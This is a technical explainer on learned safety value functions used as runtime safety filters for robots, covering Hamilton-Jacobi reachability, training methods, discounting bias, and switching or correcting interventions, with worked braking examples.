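# Learned safety value functions as runtime safety filters for robots in open-world environments

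## What a safety filter is and what its value function measures

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors and blocks commands that would make failure unavoidable. It runs once per control cycle, usually a small fraction of a second, in which the robot reads its sensors and issues its next command. The filter passes the command on unchanged if the robot could still stay safe afterward, and otherwise alters or replaces it. Researchers have built such filters for drones, cars, walking robots and robot arms. Many of these filters use a single number, the safety value, which measures how close to failure the robot will come even if it acts as safely as possible from now on.

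The controller behind the filter, called the task policy, may be a planner, a trained neural network or a human operator. Much of the current interest in filters is due to neural networks. Robots increasingly run vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement, and Weekly and Bayen (2026) argue in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that nobody can certify the safety of such a network by inspecting it. For example, a robot that carries drinks through a house may have a task policy that learned from many recorded deliveries and nearly always drives well. If it suddenly heads for a glass door at full speed, no one will find the reason in the network's millions of weights. The filter doesn't need the reason, because it only checks whether the robot can still stop.

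*The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), describes this arrangement as a separation of safety from performance, in which engineers can design the filter without knowing the robot's task and train the task policy without regard to hazards, since the policy in effect drives a robot that cannot fail. Because the filter's design doesn't depend on the task, one filter can serve many tasks.

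A safety filter need not make a robot worse at its job if the filter is perfect, meaning that it overrides an action only when the action would take the robot out of the states from which it can guarantee safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy trained and run behind such a filter does as well in the long run as the best of all safe policies. In the paper's simulated tests, training caused no safety violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered baselines. However, Hsu and colleagues note that a perfect filter is infeasible to compute for most robots of practical interest, and a filter that blocks safe actions reduces performance. This loss is called conservatism.

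### Unsafe before anything has gone wrong

The state of a robot, s, is a list of numbers sufficient to predict what happens next. For a delivery robot, these might be its position, heading and speed, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. An action, a, is what the robot can set in one control cycle, within the limits of its motors. The dynamics, f, give the next state, f(s, a). Real outcomes also depend on things the robot does not control, such as a gust of wind or a worn motor, and on errors in the model. Hsu and colleagues call all of these the disturbance.

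The designer then chooses the failure set, which contains the states that must never occur. It often includes every state in which the robot touches an obstacle, but it can also include states well before any damage occurs. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two aircraft that fail if they come within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation required by US aviation rules.

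A robot outside the failure set is still unsafe if it can no longer avoid entering it. A drone flying at a wall too fast to stop or turn has not hit anything yet, but it will. Roboticists call such situations inevitable collision states. The same problem arises with failures other than collisions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that yanks an open bag of Skittles upward by its bottom. For a moment all the sweets are still in the bag, but neither slowing down nor tilting the bag will keep them there.

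The filter therefore has to protect a safe set, which is a set of states outside the failure set in which some policy can keep the robot forever. Finding a safe set is usually easy. In a room where nothing moves, a robot that stands still is safe, but Hsu and colleagues observe that some customers may not want a robot that does nothing. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The most useful safe set is the largest one, which contains every state from which the robot can guarantee its safety.

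### The safety value function

Whether a state belongs to the largest safe set is a yes-or-no question, which is awkward to compute with. Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, got around this by asking how close a pursuer gets to an evader, which also determines whether the pursuer catches it. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, the mathematical method behind most of the filters discussed here, treats safety in the same way.

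It starts from a margin function, ℓ(s), which is negative exactly inside the failure set. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. The safety value function, V(s), is then the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from state s if it acts as safely as possible. Nakamura and colleagues state the condition that V must satisfy, known as the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

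The equation means that the worst moment of the robot's future comes either now or later. If it comes now, its margin is ℓ(s). If it comes later, its margin is the value of the next state, and the robot can pick the action that makes this value as high as possible. V(s) is the smaller of the two margins. Because V appears on both sides, the equation is a condition that V must meet at all states at once, not a formula that gives V(s) directly.

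V never exceeds ℓ, since later states can only lower the worst margin. Where V is below zero, the robot will enter the failure set whatever it does, and the states with V at or above zero make up the largest safe set. The action that attains the maximum is the safest one available, so the same function can be used both to detect danger and to choose a response. Reinforcement learning ordinarily adds up rewards over time, so a policy can collide once and still score well. Here a single collision makes the value negative, however safe the rest of the drive is.

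With a disturbance w, such as wind, in the model, the maximum over actions becomes a maximum over a of the minimum over w of V(f(s, a, w)). The robot picks its best action, and the calculation then assumes the worst disturbance within stated bounds. Bansal and colleagues explain that a guarantee has to cover the wind that happens to be worst for the chosen action, even though the wind does not react to the robot.

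### A robot braking before a wall

One case is simple enough to solve by hand, and Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works it out. A robot drives straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second in each second. The margin is simply the distance, ℓ = d. The safest action is to brake fully, which brings the robot to rest after v²/(2b) metres, and so

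V = d − v²/(2b).

With the wall 5 metres away, three cases come out as follows.

| Speed | Braking power | Stopping distance | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 2 m/s² | 4 m | +1 m |
| 5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 6.25 m | −1.25 m |
| 4 m/s | 1 m/s² (slippery floor) | 8 m | −3 m |

The margin ℓ is 5 metres in every row, so a controller that used only distance would treat the three situations alike, but the value V differs between them. In the first row, the robot can stop with a metre to spare. In the second, it needs 1.25 metres more than it has, and with the brakes fully on it will reach the wall at about 2.2 m/s. In the third, the robot moves at the same speed as in the first, but the outcome is worse than in the second because the floor has changed. The gap between ℓ and V is exactly the braking distance. Derajić points out that this gap depends only on the robot's motion, not on where the wall stands.

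We can check the Bellman equation on the first row. Suppose a control cycle lasts a tenth of a second. If the robot brakes fully, it ends the cycle 4.61 metres from the wall at 3.8 m/s, and V is still 1 metre. If it coasts at 4 m/s, it ends 4.6 metres away and V drops to 0.6. If it speeds up by 2 m/s², V drops to 0.18. Any action other than full braking lowers V. The highest value the robot can reach is therefore 1 metre, which is less than the present margin of 5, so the Bellman equation gives V = 1, the same as the formula.

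### Monitor, fallback policy and intervention rule

Hsu and colleagues compare a wide range of safety filters, including some that their inventors didn't call filters, and find the same three parts in all of them. A monitor checks whether the proposed action is safe. A fallback policy is a controller that the filter can switch to in order to preserve safety. An intervention rule determines which command is sent to the motors when the monitor finds the proposed action unsafe.

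In the braking robot, the monitor computes the value V of the state that the proposed action would produce, and the filter switches to the fallback policy, full braking, whenever that value would be negative. Suppose the task policy keeps coasting at 4 m/s towards the wall, which lowers V by 0.4 metres each cycle. After two cycles the robot is 4.2 metres from the wall and V is 0.2. A third cycle of coasting would bring V to −0.2, so the filter brakes instead, and the robot stops 20 centimetres from the wall. Until then, the filter leaves the task policy's actions unchanged. In practice, designers set the intervention threshold, δ, somewhat above zero so that the robot can still stop in time if V is slightly wrong.

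Other filters implement these three parts differently. Instead of using a value function, some monitors simulate the fallback policy forward from the next state to check whether it brings the robot safely to rest. Some intervention rules make a small correction to the command rather than switching policies outright. Filters built on a control barrier function (CBF), a function whose rate of change the filter limits at every moment, work this way and slow the robot gradually as it nears the edge of the safe set. Switching outright makes the robot's motion jerky if the task policy keeps pushing towards the edge, because control flips back and forth between the two policies.

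Every variant of the filter works by keeping the fallback available, though the robot may finish its task without ever using it. At the end of each cycle, the fallback must still be able to take over and succeed. Hsu and colleagues prove that a filter with this property keeps the robot safe whatever the task policy proposes, as long as the robot starts in a safe state and the model of its dynamics and disturbances holds.

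The last condition is hard to meet. The same filter assumes the robot can brake at 2 m/s², but on the slippery floor it can brake at only 1 m/s². Five metres from the wall at 4 m/s, the filter computes V = +1, while the correct value is −3. It steps in at 4.2 metres, as designed, and the robot slides into the wall at nearly 2.8 m/s. The designer could guard against this by treating the floor as a disturbance and assuming the lower braking rate everywhere. A robot travelling at 4 m/s would then start braking 8 metres before every wall, even on dry floors, where 4 metres are enough. In a house, this would effectively rule out travelling at that speed. Neither setting suits a robot that crosses both kinds of floor, so a fixed value function is a poor fit for changing conditions.

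### Why exact computation stops at about six dimensions

For the braking robot, the value function is a one-line formula. Most robots have no such formula, and the standard numerical method, which Derajić describes, computes V on a grid. The solver divides the range of every state variable into steps and stores one number for each combination, starting with the margin ℓ. It then works backwards in time. At each grid point, it finds the action that does best against the worst disturbance, updates the stored value accordingly, and caps the result at ℓ. The first pass expands the negative region to include states that are a moment away from unavoidable failure, and later passes expand it further. When the stored values stop changing, they equal V up to numerical error, and the robot can look up V at any state by interpolating between grid points.

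A grid becomes impractical as variables are added because the number of points grows exponentially, a problem usually called the curse of dimensionality, the term Bansal and colleagues use. The braking robot has two variables, so 51 steps per variable give 2,601 grid points. Four variables give 6.8 million points, and six give about 17.6 billion, which take up some 70 gigabytes at four bytes each. A robot arm with seven joints has at least fourteen variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need nearly 10²⁴ points, which no computer can store. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, and Derajić puts it at roughly five or six.

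Faster hardware has moved the limit very little. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that recomputes V for a three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds, fast enough to run inside the control loop instead of once in advance, as was earlier practice. In four dimensions, with 51 points per axis, their solver takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times too long for a robot that updates 30 times a second. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of points, the same calculation would take about ten minutes in six dimensions and more than two weeks in eight. Weekly and Bayen say that the exponential growth is unchanged and that learned approximations remain among the appropriate tools above four dimensions.

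With 31 grid points per axis instead of 51, solving the four-dimensional problem takes only 16 milliseconds, but Weekly and Bayen call that resolution coarse. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, don't use a grid. They consider the main weakness of grid methods to be that V must be solved for in advance, which becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows. While the robot drives, their planner calculates a range that is certain to contain every state a candidate plan could lead to under bounded disturbances. They use it with a six-dimensional car model. The range can be wider than the true spread of outcomes, so the planner may reject safe plans.

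A second limit affects even small robots. The failure set contains the obstacles, so each grid solution holds for only one arrangement of them. If a table is moved, the solver has to start again. Strictly speaking, a robot that learns a building's layout from its own sensors would need a new solution after every scan.

These limits are the reason for learning V. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to approximate the function because existing exact tools were impractical beyond small problems. A neural network stores the function in its weights instead of point by point, so its size need not grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the robot can query it within a control cycle. A network can also take a description of the surroundings as an input and so cover many arrangements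 of obstacles. However, Weekly and Bayen note that a learned value function is harder to certify. There is a theory of the numerical error in a grid solution, whereas a network may be accurate on average and still have the wrong sign at the robot's current state.

### What "open-world" means

Every guarantee that a filter offers holds only under certain conditions. Engineers of self-driving cars call the full list of these conditions the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather and traffic they designed the system for. Such a list can be short and complete for a factory, but nobody can complete it for the open world, because the layouts, physical conditions, objects and hazards that a robot will meet there are not fixed in advance.

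In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) consider a household robot carrying a hot drink past people and pets. A chair may move into its path, the floor may have less grip than expected, a new task may arrive while the robot still holds the cup, or its perception may miss a person. They ask that unfamiliar conditions never silently switch off the robot's protection, but not that the robot finish every job under those conditions.

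These changes affect different parts of the calculation of V, and some are much harder to deal with than others. A moved chair changes the margin function ℓ, and a robot with working sensors can measure the new distances. A slippery floor changes the dynamics f. Distance sensors can't detect this change, and the robot may discover it only when it brakes. An unfamiliar object can change both ℓ and f. For example, a full container takes up room and limits how sharply the robot can stop without a spill.

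The hardest hazards are those missing from the failure set. Some depend on context that a map of obstacles does not contain. The test tasks in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) include a line of cones that closes off part of a warehouse, an operating forklift that the robot must stay at least a metre away from, and a wet-floor sign in a hospital. The floor behind the sign is free of obstacles, so a filter that only prevents collisions would let the robot drive across it.

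Other failures depend on how objects are connected. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. Suppose the failure set contains only contact between the arm and the pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, so V stays well above zero, which is correct for the failure set the designer specified. The filter passes every action, and the cord pulls the pitcher off the table.

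## How the value function is learned

Every training method takes the failure set and the margin function ℓ as given and learns V from them, so training cannot reveal a hazard missing from them, such as the snagged cord. Ordinary supervised learning would need many states labelled with their correct values, and nobody can compute those labels for a robot with more than about six state variables. Researchers instead train the network to satisfy the Bellman equation, which the correct V must satisfy. If a candidate function violates the equation at some state, its value is wrong either there or at the next state, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mismatch.

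### Training on the equation itself

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) applies this idea to the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation, in which the control cycle shrinks to nothing. The network takes in a state s and a time t and returns V(s, t), the lowest margin the robot will reach between t and a fixed end time T. At T no future remains, so V(s, T) is simply ℓ(s). At earlier times V must satisfy

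min{ ∂V/∂t + max over a of (∇V · ṡ), ℓ − V } = 0

Here ∇V is the slope of V in each state variable and ṡ is the rate at which the state changes under action a, so their product is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves.

Over a long horizon, the braking robot's value is V = d − v²/(2b), which doesn't depend on t. V rises by 1 for each metre of distance and falls by v/b for each metre per second of speed. Under full braking, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate b, so V changes at a rate of −v + (v/b)·b = 0, as the equation requires. A network that returned only the distance to the wall would not satisfy the equation. Its output would fall at rate v whatever the robot did, so at 4 m/s the left side would be −4 instead of 0.

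Bansal and Tomlin train a network to minimise the sum of two errors: the gap between V(s, T) and ℓ(s) at the end time T, and the size of the equation's left side at randomly drawn states and times. Without the first error, training could settle on a useless solution to the equation, such as the same low value everywhere. Training begins at T and gradually extends to earlier times. The finished network gives V, and its slopes give the safest action.

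The network has to get the value function's slopes right as well as its values, because both the equation and the safest action depend on the slopes. Bansal and Tomlin therefore built their network from sine functions, and the alternatives they tried had errors about ten times as large. On a three-variable pursuit problem with a known answer, the network mislabelled 0.43% of the volume after 16 hours of training. A nine-variable problem with three vehicles took 20 hours and a ten-variable one took 25, so training time grew far more slowly with the number of variables than a grid's computing time would. Bansal and Tomlin don't expect the method to avoid the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simpler structure than you would expect from their number of variables.

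Later work has tried to remove the dependence on slopes. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) divide the horizon into windows and train a separate network for each, starting with the last. They freeze each network once it is trained and use its values as the end condition for the preceding window. To find the safest action, they try each motor command at its maximum and minimum while holding the others fixed, and compare the values of the resulting states. This works because for many robots the safest action lies at a limit, as full braking does. They note that the method is less suited to tasks that need finer control, such as dexterous manipulation.

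In one test, a simulated drone with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate. The method labelled 0.14% of the states that ended in failure as safe, compared with 1.95% for DeepReachMPC, a 2025 successor to DeepReach. On an 80-variable problem, the two methods were about equally accurate, each with a false-safe rate near 2%. That problem is easier than its size suggests because its equations split into simple parts, which is also why the exact answer is known.

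Another test used a radio-controlled car and a network whose inputs were a 128-by-128-pixel overhead map and the car's speed and steering. With the filter, the car drove ten laps of an unfamiliar track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision. Without it, the car collided three times in the first lap. External cameras tracked the car's position throughout, so the test provides little evidence about errors in the car's own perception.

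### Reinforcement learning and the discount factor

Methods in the DeepReach family sample states from the whole state space. According to Feng and colleagues, this scales poorly for robots that make and break contact with objects. Reinforcement learning needs only the states that a robot, usually simulated, visits while it acts. At each visited state, the algorithm uses the current network to compute the right side of the Bellman equation, then moves V(s) towards the result.

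Applied directly, this procedure can converge to the wrong function. Suppose that ℓ is never lower than −1. A function equal to −5 everywhere then satisfies V = min{ℓ, max V(next)}, because −5 is always the smaller term. To rule out such solutions, Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, it stops now and only the present margin counts. The update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at most γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same function from any starting guess.

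The function it converges to is not quite the true V. Suppose that the margin is +1 at every step until an unavoidable failure, where it is −1. The true value is −1 all along, since the robot is doomed from the start. One step before failure, the discounted equation gives (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Each further step back multiplies the gap between V and 1 by γ, so k steps before failure

V = 1 − 2γᵏ.

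This becomes positive once γᵏ drops below one half, and the function then labels doomed states as safe. The table shows where that happens. Its last column gives the discounted value for the braking robot that drives at 5 m/s towards a wall 5 metres away, with 0.1-second cycles. The true value is −1.25 metres.

| γ | Doomed states look safe from | At 10 cycles per second | Braking robot's value |
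|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps before failure | 0.7 s | +2.09 m |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 6.9 s | −0.73 m |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 69.3 s | −1.20 m |

With γ = 0.9, a robot that cannot stop in time appears to have a safety margin of two metres. Discounting can make the value too high but never too low, because it mixes in present margins, which are never lower than the true value V.

A high γ reduces the bias but slows learning. Repeated exact updates shrink an initial error to 1% of its size in 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and in 459 rounds at γ = 0.99. Researchers therefore start with a low γ and raise it during training, so that each stage begins with a function that is already nearly right. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) raises the per-step γ from about 0.905 to 0.9999. At the final setting, doomed states in the example above look safe only if failure is at least 6,932 steps away.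 *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) instead alters the equation so that it is a contraction but keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in place. Its numerical results agree closely with exact solutions.

Even with a high γ, each update carries information about a failure back by only one step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on a simulated humanoid with 37 joints. The first used the discounted equation, with γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99, and labelled as safe 49% of the states that led to a loss of balance. The second learned from longer stretches of recorded motion. Its training target was the lowest margin over a random number of steps, combined in most cases with the network's own estimate for the final state. It mislabelled only 0.2% of the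 states that led to a loss of balance. On recordings of a real humanoid that people pushed, the error rates were 45% for the first network and 20% for the second, so the longer targets still helped, but much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make distant outcomes harder to predict on real hardware.

### Training against an adversary

Designers account for wind, worn motors or a slippery floor by adding a second policy that chooses the disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the discounted equation for this case, which uses the worst disturbance, as the undiscounted equation does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) shows that this version is still a contraction and applies it to road vehicles.

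In practice, three components are trained together. The safety policy learns actions that raise V, the adversary learns disturbances that lower it, and the value network learns to predict the outcome. For the braking robot, an adversary that can vary the floor's grip would learn to make the floor slippery as the robot nears the wall. After training, engineers discard the adversary, keep the value network, and use the safety policy as the filter's fallback.

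Training is difficult because each component learns from the other two while they are still changing. Feng and colleagues compared their method with ISAACS, an adversarial method published by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac in 2023. On the drone problem, ISAACS labelled 68% of failing states as safe, and its safety policy never succeeded. These results come from the developers of a competing method, though they used the official ISAACS code and report tuning it carefully. Feng and colleagues' method also trains against worst-case disturbances, but it finds them by the same probing it uses for actions, so its two policies learn from labelled examples instead of from each other.

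Choosing the adversary's strength involves the same trade-off as choosing a braking rate to assume for slippery floors. Feng and colleagues made the strength an input to the network, so an operator can set it when deploying the robot. On the real car, a setting of two-thirds of the maximum was enough to compensate for about 50 milliseconds of delay and a mismatch between the car's controls and those in simulation.

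### Learning from recorded transitions alone

Model-free methods can learn V for robots that have no trustworthy equations of motion, because these methods need only recorded transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the state one cycle later, and the safety margins at both states. The recorded action is rarely the safest one, which is a problem because V is defined for the safest action.

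Kim and Kim solve this by training two networks together. One estimates V, and the other estimates how fast V changes under any given action. Suppose the braking robot has a true value of 1 metre and coasts for a tenth of a second. The value drops to 0.6, so the second network learns that coasting lowers V by 4 metres per second. Adding the lost 0.4 metres back to the next state's value of 0.6 gives the first network the correct value of 1, even though the robot never braked. Training minimises the squared difference between each network's output and a target of this kind. The filter uses the learned rate to find the smallest safe correction to a command.

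For a mass pushed along a line between two limits, the networks closely matched the exact solution at four cycle lengths. Kim and Kim also ran the filter while training new task policies, where it greatly reduced failures. One test robot, Hopper, is a simulated one-legged jumper whose abrupt foot strikes violate the theory's smoothness assumption. The filter found no acceptable command in 0.23% of a million calls on Hopper, but always found one on three simpler systems. The networks learn partly from failures, which did no damage here because all of these results come from simulation.

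*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses standard Q-learning but changes the reward. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s. The robot receives a reward of up to 1 for each safe step and a penalty on failure. If the penalty were fixed, discounting would make a distant failure count for little, as it does in the safety Bellman equation. Sue and colleagues make the penalty grow with the time step t, as 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which cancels the discount. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 at the start of an episode and 273 after a hundred steps. The rewards for safe steps before a failure can never outweigh this penalty, so in theory every state from which failure is inevitable has a negative value.

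In Sue and colleagues' experiments, the zero threshold was too low. A simulated car needed a threshold of about 67 to stay safe in all test runs. They also tested the filter on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The limb was not allowed to bend more than 30 degrees, and their best learned model of it was off by about 15 degrees. With the threshold at 90, the filter kept the limb within the limit, but they call the result very conservative.

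### The best policy's value and one policy's value

The V in the Bellman equation belongs to the best possible safety policy. If the maximum over actions is replaced by the action that a particular policy π would take, the equation gives a different function:

V^π(s) = min{ ℓ(s), V^π(f(s, π(s))) }

V^π is never higher than V, and can be much lower. If the braking robot is moving at 4 m/s, 5 metres from the wall, and its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s², full braking stops it in 4 metres, so V is +1 metre. A policy that brakes at half strength needs 8 metres to stop, so V^π is −3 metres, even though the state is safe under full braking.

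V^π is easier to learn because the algorithm only has to observe what π does, not search for the best action. If π is the fallback policy, a filter based on V^π is sound but intervenes earlier than necessary. If π is the task policy, a negative value predicts that the policy will fail without intervention, but doesn't show whether other actions could still save the robot. The filter therefore also has to learn or compute a recovery.

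*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang et al., 2024) uses a learned value function on a four-legged robot. One policy drives the robot towards a goal at high speed among obstacles. A reach-avoid network, trained on that policy's behaviour in simulation, predicts whether the robot will reach the goal without a collision. When the network predicts failure, a recovery policy takes over and follows a velocity command. The robot searches for a command that leads to a state from which the first policy would succeed again. The robot reached about 3.1 m/s with onboard sensing and computing, while earlier controllers that avoided collisions had mostly stayed below 1 m/s.

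*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) does the same for a robot arm that picks up sweets, using a task policy that learned from 45 human demonstrations per task. Its margin combines three scores: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. To obtain failures without breaking anything, Ahmed and Begum built a simulated copy of the workspace from 100 photographs. They ran the policy about 500 times per task with objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees, and about 40% of the runs failed. They then worked backwards from each outcome, +1 for success and −1 for failure, with

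Q(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s, a), γ Q(s′, π(s′)) }

where s′ is the next state. This form of discounting has a different effect from that of Fisac and colleagues. It shrinks values towards zero but cannot change their sign, so a doomed state stays negative however far off the failure is. It would not suit a robot that must stay safe indefinitely, because the value of every permanently safe state would shrink to zero. Here each task ends, and success supplies a positive value to work back from.

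When Q is negative, the filter adjusts the proposed action in small steps in the direction that raises Q, so Q must have a usable slope. Ahmed and Begum also trained a plain classifier on safe and unsafe states. It detected danger nearly as well as Q, but its output was almost flat across the unsafe region, and corrections based on it succeeded only 7% of the time. With the full method, task success rose from 20–25% to 100%, both in simulation and in 50 real runs per task. The network labelled 0.84% of unsafe states as safe, but that figure depends on the simulated copy, which predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Ahmed and Begum also found the predictions unreliable for objects displaced further than in training.

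When the task policy changes, the best policy's value function stays valid because it doesn't involve the task policy, but a value function for one task policy goes out of date, even if the robot and the room are the same. For *Agile But Safe*, engineers would have to retrain the reach-avoid network, but they could in principle keep the recovery policy, since it only follows velocity commands. For TAIL-Safe, they would have to repeat the simulated runs (about two hours), retrain the value network (45 minutes), and refit the score for resemblance to the demonstrations, because that score relies on the task policy's own image processing.

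### Typical errors and why their direction matters

Networks trained on the HJ equation tend to be inaccurate where V has sharp edges. Feng and colleagues found ripples in DeepReachMPC's value function on the drone problem. Errors near the end time can also spread to earlier times as training works backwards. Reinforcement learning tends to miss distant failures and has little data on states that the robot seldom visited. Methods that learn from a simulator or from recordings inherit the flaws of their data, as happened with the soft limb and the failed grasps, and training inside a world model carries the same risk.

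Learned functions also tend to overestimate safety because the update takes the maximum over actions. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or too low. The larger of the two estimates is too high three times out of four, and the update passes this error back to earlier states. To counter this, Kim and Kim train two value networks and use the lower estimate for the next state.

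Overestimating V does more harm than underestimating it by the same amount. If a filter brakes when its estimate of V reaches zero, an estimate that is half a metre too low stops the robot half a metre early, but one that is half a metre too high makes it brake too late to avoid hitting the wall at 1.4 m/s. The filter also lets the task policy drive into regions where V is overestimated, but keeps the robot out of regions where V is underestimated. Feng and colleagues therefore give extra training weight to states that the network labels safe but that lead to failure in simulations of the learned policies. Designers can also raise the intervention threshold, and statistical tests can help them decide by how much.

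However, a value function that avoids overestimates can still make a poor filter. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, two cars had to pass each other beside a stranded vehicle, starting from positions where this was possible. DeepReachMPC labelled none of the starting states safe, so its false-safe rate, the share of failed runs that had been labelled safe, was zero. A filter built on it would have intervened from the start. Feng and colleagues' own method had a false-safe rate of 100% because it had labelled all the failed runs safe, but only 286 of 100,000 runs failed.

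## What the filter does in each control cycle

In each control cycle, the robot estimates its state from sensor readings, the task policy proposes an action, and the filter evaluates that action before any command reaches the motors.

These steps can run at different rates. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects 10 times a second, and software reduces each scan to the nearest point in each of 64 directions. The task policy and the filter run 50 times a second, so about five consecutive decisions use the same scan, each with new readings from the robot's own body. They output target joint positions, which a simple motor controller tracks 1,000 times a second.

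### Three ways to query the value function

The simplest filter evaluates V at the current state and intervenes if the result is at or below δ. It doesn't evaluate the proposed action, so δ must be at least as large as the biggest drop in V that any action could cause before the next check. With δ = 0, the filter would let the braking robot coast from a V of 0.2 metres to −0.2 metres and intervene too late. At 4 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second lowers V by 0.82 metres, so δ would have to be at least that large.

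A look-ahead filter predicts the next state, f(s, a), and evaluates V there, so it needs an onboard dynamics model. Robots that work from camera images often use a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how actions change it. The third option is a state-action critic, Q(s, a), a network that directly estimates the value an action leads to from the current state and the action, so the filter doesn't need to predict the next state.

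Whether look-ahead or the critic works better depends on which network is more accurate. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried both on a simulated humanoid that had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl. Without a filter, the robot violated the constraint for an average of 4.98 time steps per episode. The table shows the averages for two of the vision networks they used to process the images, neither of which they trained further.

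| Vision network | Critic only | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| R3M | 1.88 | 8.14 |

With R3M, look-ahead was worse than no filter, because the world model predicted poorly from that network's output. In a driving task, R3M had half as many violations with look-ahead as with the critic, but the car never reached its goal. Training the vision network further along with the filter usually reduced violations. It also made the existing world model useless, because that model had learned from the old network's output. Only the critic could then be used without lengthy retraining.

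The filter uses critics to evaluate the task policy's actions, but critics learn mostly from the safety policy's actions. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, where a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles. A safety policy may never grasp the bag, so its data contain little about what happens when the arm drags or lifts it. With a critic trained only on such data, the filter let through erratic movements, and the arm spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. The team fixed this by letting the task policy choose the actions in about half of the training episodes.

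### Switching to the fallback

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the standard switching rule with look-ahead:

- if V(f(s, a_task)) > δ, execute the proposed action a_task
- if V(f(s, a_task)) ≤ δ, execute the fallback action π_safe(s)

The rule compares one number with a threshold, so it works with any value function, however irregular. Its drawback is chattering, or jerky switching between the task policy and the fallback. For example, if a task policy keeps steering towards a corridor wall, a filter that runs ten times a second could reverse the steering ten times a second. Engineers can keep the fallback in control until V has risen past a second, higher threshold, but this makes each intervention longer.

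Switching can also stop the robot from finishing its task. Nakamura and colleagues' arm had a task policy that sometimes grasped the bag by the wrong end, because they had deliberately trained it on such grasps. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62% of 60 trials and succeeded in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill, but success stayed at 38% because the arm stalled in the trials where it would have spilled.

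Another remedy is to train the task policy with the filter in place, so that it learns to avoid triggering interventions. In a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues' policy earned an average return of 19.2 when trained this way and 9.0 when the filter was added only after training. However, this makes the task and filter less independent, because a policy trained without the filter doesn't get this benefit.

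### Correcting the action instead

A filter can also look for the safe action closest to the proposed one. Hsu and colleagues describe the usual form, which comes from control barrier functions. With V in that role and a threshold δ, the filter solves this problem in every cycle:

minimise ½‖a − a_task‖² over the available actions a

subject to ∇V(s) · ṡ(s, a) ≥ −α (V(s) − δ)

The left side of the condition is the rate at which V changes under action a, and α is a positive constant. The closer V is to δ, the more slowly it may fall, and at δ it may not fall at all. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as motor forces usually do, the condition is linear in a. The problem is then a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

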